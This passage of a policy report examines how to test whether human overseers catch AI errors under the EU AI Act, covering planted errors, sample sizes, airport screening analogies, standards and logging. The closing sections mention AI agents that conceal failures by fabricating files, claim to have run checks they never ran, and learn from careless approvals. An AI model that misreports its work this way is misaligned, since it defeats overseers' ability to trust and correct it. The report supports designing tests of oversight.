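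The office could also put an invented case into the queue. Some airport systems similarly show screeners a pre-recorded image of a whole bag. Because the images are recorded in advance, staff can remove unrealistic ones and include harmless bags to count false alarms. An invented case puts no real claimant at risk. But the most careful caseworkers are the most likely to look up the claimant in another database, where they will find nothing.

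An auditor can plant errors to measure what share of them overseers catch. An auditor who only needs to know whether overseers correct more errors than they add can instead check whether well over half of a random sample of overrides were right, but this doesn't show how many errors the overseers missed.

### How many errors are enough

Suppose overseers catch half of all wrong outputs. Estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes

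1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 385 errors.

If the office waits for natural errors instead, and the system errs in 1% of cases, the office needs about 38,500 cases to find about 385 errors. Someone must also establish the right answer in every case. At ten minutes each, that takes over 6,400 hours, or about four years of work for one person.

| Margin of error | Planted errors | Fully checked cases if 5% are wrong | Fully checked cases if 1% are wrong |
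|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 97 | 1,940 | 9,700 |
| 5 points | 385 | 7,700 | 38,500 |
| 3 points | 1,068 | 21,360 | 106,800 |

Planting errors reduces the checking needed, but the test can still take a long time. If testers plant errors in 1% of cases, overseers must work through 38,500 cases to see 385 planted errors. Planting them more often would make the test quicker, but errors would then be less rare than usual and probably easier to spot. Airports regard this as an advantage, since extra threats may keep screeners alert to real ones. Permanent planting could also keep an office's overseers alert. But an office that plants errors for only one month will probably overestimate how well its staff perform for the rest of the year.

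The figure of 385 planted errors is for a whole office and assumes that each error is an independent test. If overseers differ a lot, the office needs more errors and should spread them over many people. Judging individuals takes far longer, because an overseer who reviews 50 cases a day for 220 days a year would see only 110 planted errors in that time at a rate of 1%. By the airport's figures, 110 errors might be enough for a rough comparison but not for a decision about somebody's job.

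A randomised trial can show whether oversight reduces harm, which even a precise detection rate cannot. Serious harm is usually rare, so the trial has to be large. The table gives the number of cases needed in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in harm at the usual 5% significance level.

| Fall in the share of cases with serious harm | Cases per group |
|---|---|
| 10% to 8% | 3,200 |
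| 1.0% to 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 1.0% to 0.8% | 35,000 |
| 0.1% to 0.08% | 353,000 |

The MASAI mammography trial included almost 106,000 women but could not establish whether the fall in interval cancers was real, because fewer than two women in 1,000 had an interval cancer. A trial of oversight may need to be larger than the table suggests, because cases handled by the same overseer tend to have similar outcomes. If researchers assign overseers to the groups, and each overseer handles 100 cases, even a correlation of 0.01 between the outcomes of those cases roughly doubles the number of cases required.

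Once the law requires an overseer, a trial can no longer include a group without one, but it can still compare kinds of oversight, such as giving overseers two minutes per file versus ten.

### What can go wrong with planted errors

Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners on 600 threat image projection (TIP) images. About one image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Objects at odd angles were easier to detect. Without them, the researchers estimate, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8% of the images instead of 11.7%, so the distortion was small.

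Overseers could catch planted errors much more often than real ones if testers invent crude mistakes. Using the AI system's own past errors would be more realistic, but an office mostly knows about the errors somebody noticed, so these are probably also easier to catch than average. Random audits would find some of the errors nobody noticed.

The result also depends on which errors the testers plant. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. The overseers ran tests and inspected the output, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. The share of defects they found varied widely between tasks, while their confidence stayed the same. An organisation should therefore report the detection rate for each type of error separately, since a good average may hide a type that everyone misses.

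Discrimination is hard to plant because a single biased recommendation may look reasonable. A tester could instead bias a few hundred recommendations in a simulation and see whether the person who monitors the totals notices.

Staff can also learn to recognise the test. The airport replaced at least 10% of its TIP images each year, yet screeners' scores kept rising, and Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from skill rather than familiarity with the images. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%. They also warn that screeners who learn that a suspicious item is not a TIP image may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. Someone overseeing an AI system might make the same mistake after querying an output and learning that it was not a test.

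In some settings, a planted error could harm someone if it isn't withdrawn. The fake bomb image used to test an airport screener disappears from the screen, but a false benefit refusal may reach another department before the tester can stop it. The software therefore has to hold back every planted output automatically, even when the overseer misses it. Where a decision takes effect immediately, as with a drug dose, even a brief failure of that safeguard is too dangerous, so tests should be run in a simulation.

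Mitchell and colleagues add that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may reuse the results in performance reviews. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less useful once people are rewarded for it. An overseer who fears missing a planted error can score nearly 100% on detection by rejecting almost everything. Deployers therefore have to track false overrides as well as detection rates, and would do better to use the early results to fix workloads and screens than to discipline people.

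### Evidence before a system goes into use

In his 2021 review of oversight policies, Ben Green proposed that government agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public would then have to approve the case before the agency could adopt the system. Agencies usually adopt a system first, then appoint an overseer and learn from the failures.

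The strongest reason for Green's proposal is that oversight has often fallen short when researchers measured it. But evidence from before adoption comes mostly from laboratories and simulations, which poorly predict the share of errors overseers catch at work. A strict rule could also keep out software that would improve on a bad existing process, even though nobody had to justify that process with evidence. A limited introduction might address both problems. An agency could pass a simulated test first, then use the system in a few offices with planted errors, and expand only if the results held up.

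An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, called for compulsory randomised trials within conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that its system meets the Act's requirements. The Act as adopted does not require such trials. The article also called for the law to acknowledge that oversight may not work for every use, and argued that a system should not be introduced in its current form if overseers cannot prevent its biases.

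Trials fit awkwardly into conformity assessment, because a provider could run an excellent trial with rested professionals and then sell the system to an office that allows thirty seconds per file. The number of cases a trial needs depends on the outcome it measures. Measuring serious harm might take 70,000 cases, but showing that a new screen design raises detection from 40% to 50% takes only about 385 planted errors in each group.

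### Checklists or tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways of checking compliance with Article 14. An auditor with a checklist would ask whether overseers know about automation bias and have been trained, and whether there is a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers would monitor a system for a set period while researchers recorded which errors the overseers caught.

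Draft aviation security rules from the Council of the EU make a similar distinction between a "verification", which establishes whether a measure is in place, and a "test", which simulates an attack to examine whether the measure works.

Inspectors can use the same inexpensive checklist in many workplaces. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into detailed questions for hiring software, such as how overseers learn to interpret explanations and whether they can correct a ranking. An employer could answer them all satisfactorily even if its overseers never caught an error. Langer and colleagues point out that without concrete standards, a company could justify almost any arrangement after the fact as the best possible one.

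*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) proposes that auditors examine correction rates, reasons for rejection and review times. Because a high correction rate is not necessarily desirable, it says auditors must also review individual cases. This is better than checking training certificates, but it doesn't count the errors that overseers miss.

Tests require expertise in psychology and experimental methods, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. Langer and colleagues worry particularly that small businesses, which may have no compliance department, could avoid using AI because of the uncertainty. Small businesses also have fewer cases in which to plant errors. A firm that screens 500 job applicants a year would have to plant errors in most of its files to reach 385.

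Small firms could pool their tests. If forty firms using the same software each planted ten errors, they would have 400 in total. The result would be an average, so it would not show which firms were doing badly. But the firms could establish that oversight works under certain conditions, such as ten minutes per file and access to the original application. An inspector could then use a short checklist to verify that each firm meets those conditions. Langer and colleagues also favour combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by running tests when a checklist gives unclear results.

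Until the Act's duties begin, customers can ask for such tests. Bauer notes that, before late 2027, contracts are practically the only way to settle whether a human fallback is real. A bank, for example, could require a provider to supply a set of realistic errors with the software.

### The draft standard and Spain's guide

The details of Article 14 will depend heavily on European standards. Following them is voluntary, but once the Commission has published the reference to a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The German standards body DIN opened the draft standard on human oversight for public comment from August to October 2026. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes a clause on testing for automation bias and a separate clause on awareness of it. Other clauses cover reaction times, overload,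 and keeping reviewers of biometric matches independent of each other.

A compulsory test would go further than Article 14, which requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias. How much further depends on whether the final text sets a sample size, a realistic error rate and a pass mark. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that standards should refer to the latest research on how people work with AI and should hold both providers and deployers accountable. Otherwise, companies could keep passing a test fixed in 2026 after it had become outdated.

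The guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), is more concrete. It recommends that providers build a "forced error" mode into high-risk systems. The mode produces deliberate mistakes, and the deployer analyses how its staff respond, both before the system goes live and during training. In one example, the software proposes an unsuitable dose of insulin, and the doctor has to notice, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. The guide is not legally binding, and it does not specify how many errors staff should see or catch.

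AESIA restricts the mode to test environments because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real mistake. That is clearly right for insulin dosing, but staff in a test environment know they are being tested and have no backlog, so a good result doesn't show how they perform when busy. For decisions that take days to issue, such as grants, putting invented cases in the live queue would provide better evidence at little risk.

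### What the Act's records will contain

The AI Act will produce three kinds of record. High-risk systems must automatically log events that help identify risks and monitor their operation, and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Providers must run post-market monitoring, collecting and analysing data on how a system performs throughout its life. They must also report serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of fundamental rights obligations, to the authorities.

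For remote biometric identification, the Act specifies some of the log's contents, including who verified a match. For other systems, it largely leaves open what to record, so a log might include the software's score but not the overseer's decision. AESIA recommends recording both the system's proposed action and the person's final one. Both are needed to calculate an override rate or compare the outcome with the AI-alone result.

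Standards may fill part of the gap. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), an international standard on AI logging, provides a common model for recording events so that logs are useful for audits and long-term oversight. Smith reported in *Two standards, one architecture* (June 2026) that neither this standard nor its European counterpart was final.

However, the Act does not require deployers to record why an overseer overrode an output, and a log cannot contain the right answer unless somebody establishes it. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. A bank can need several years to learn whether a borrower repays, and an asylum appeal can outlast the logs. Deployers that want to evaluate oversight should keep a random sample of cases for longer, with personal data protected, and link them to later appeals, complaints and audits.

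Serious-incident reports, like accident records, omit the total number of cases in which an incident could have occurred. The number of reports may also rise when oversight improves, because attentive overseers recognise and report more incidents. Post-market monitoring is more promising because it has to cover normal operation as well as failures. A provider could include its customers' planted-error results in this monitoring, which would give regulators comparable figures for many workplaces.

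### Testing the law itself

A company may oversee its AI well for reasons other than the law. Because the Act takes effect in stages and exempts existing systems, researchers have several chances to compare organisations that have the duty with others that do not.

| Comparison | Opportunity | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses and Annex I products | Only Annex III uses have the duties from December 2027 to August 2028 | Hiring software and medical devices differ greatly, and eight months is short |
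| Systems from just before and just after December 2027 | Similar products, but only the newer ones have the duties | Providers may rush weaker products out before the deadline |
| Public authorities and private firms with the same older system | Authorities must comply by August 2030, while firms can remain exempt | Authorities may comply early, and a redesign could bring the firms under the Act too |

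The last comparison looks the most useful. Suppose a ministry and several companies buy the same recruitment software in 2027, and researchers plant the same errors at each organisation in 2029 and again in 2031. If detection rises from 40% to 52% in the ministry and from 40% to 43% in the companies, the best estimate of the law's effect is 9 percentage points. Subtracting the companies' 3-point improvement removes the effect of changes that affected everyone, such as growing experience with AI. The method assumes that, without the law, the ministry would have improved as much as the companies did.

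Researchers would need to plant errors in many organisations, because results at a single ministry might change for another reason, such as new managers in 2030. To detect an effect of 10 points reliably, they would need about 760 planted errors in each group at each date, or some 3,000 in total. They should also record caseloads, review times and the overseers' authority. If detection didn't improve, they could use those records to tell whether employers had ignored the duty or had given overseers more time to no effect.

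An authority could get a cleaner comparison by choosing at random which deployers to inspect first. All of them would have the same legal duties, so nobody would lose legal protection. The result would show what inspections add, which is a narrower question than whether the law works, but a regulator can act on the answer.

Measurements for the earlier comparisons have to start before 2 December 2027. Even measurements started now may be too late, because some organisations will have prepared for the original deadline of August 2026. If those preparations improved oversight before the first measurement, a study would underestimate the Act's effect.

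### When an old result no longer counts

Langer and colleagues do not settle how often to repeat a test, or whether a software update or a change of staff should trigger one. AESIA advises deployers to pay special attention whenever the data or the model changes. Repeating a full test after every minor fix would be wasteful, but an update can turn a good result into a bad one even if the overseers behave exactly as before.

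Suppose overseers catch 40% of wrong outputs and wrongly reject 1.5% of right ones. If 5% of the system's outputs are wrong, they correct 200 errors per 10,000 outputs and add about 143. After an update that cuts the error rate to 1%, they correct 40 and add about 149, so oversight now adds more errors than it corrects.

A deployer can often tell whether an update matters by running the old and new versions on the same few thousand archived cases. If the outputs hardly differ and the new errors resemble the old ones, the earlier test result probably still holds. The deployer needs a new test if the system makes different kinds of mistake, becomes much more or less accurate, or explains its outputs differently. It also needs one if it uses the system for new kinds of case or cuts the time for each review.

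When an AI agent replaces a system that makes single recommendations, earlier results from testing overseers no longer apply. A recruiter who could spot a wrong ranking may now have to supervise software that searches for candidates, writes to them, changes their records and arranges interviews. Mitchell and colleagues note that nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance, and that testing many-step behaviour costs substantially more than testing single answers. Overseers must keep track of plans, tools and intermediate results that appear faster than they can read them, and repeated requests for permission lead people to approve without looking.

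A test for agents therefore has to cover whole tasks. A tester might have the agent alter the wrong file halfway through, or claim to have passed a check it never ran, and record whether the overseer stops the agent before the damage is irreversible. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files, so planted errors should include misleading reports as well as ordinary mistakes. Testers can also compare an agent's account of its work with the raw log of its actions.

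Some agents also learn from their users' approvals. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a tired overseer's approvals can then train a system to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. Testers would have to keep planted errors out of the training data, because an agent could otherwise learn from any that an overseer approved by mistake. Because such an agent keeps changing in use, a test done before it was introduced would go out of date even if no update was announced, so its deployer would have to plant errors continuously, as airports do.
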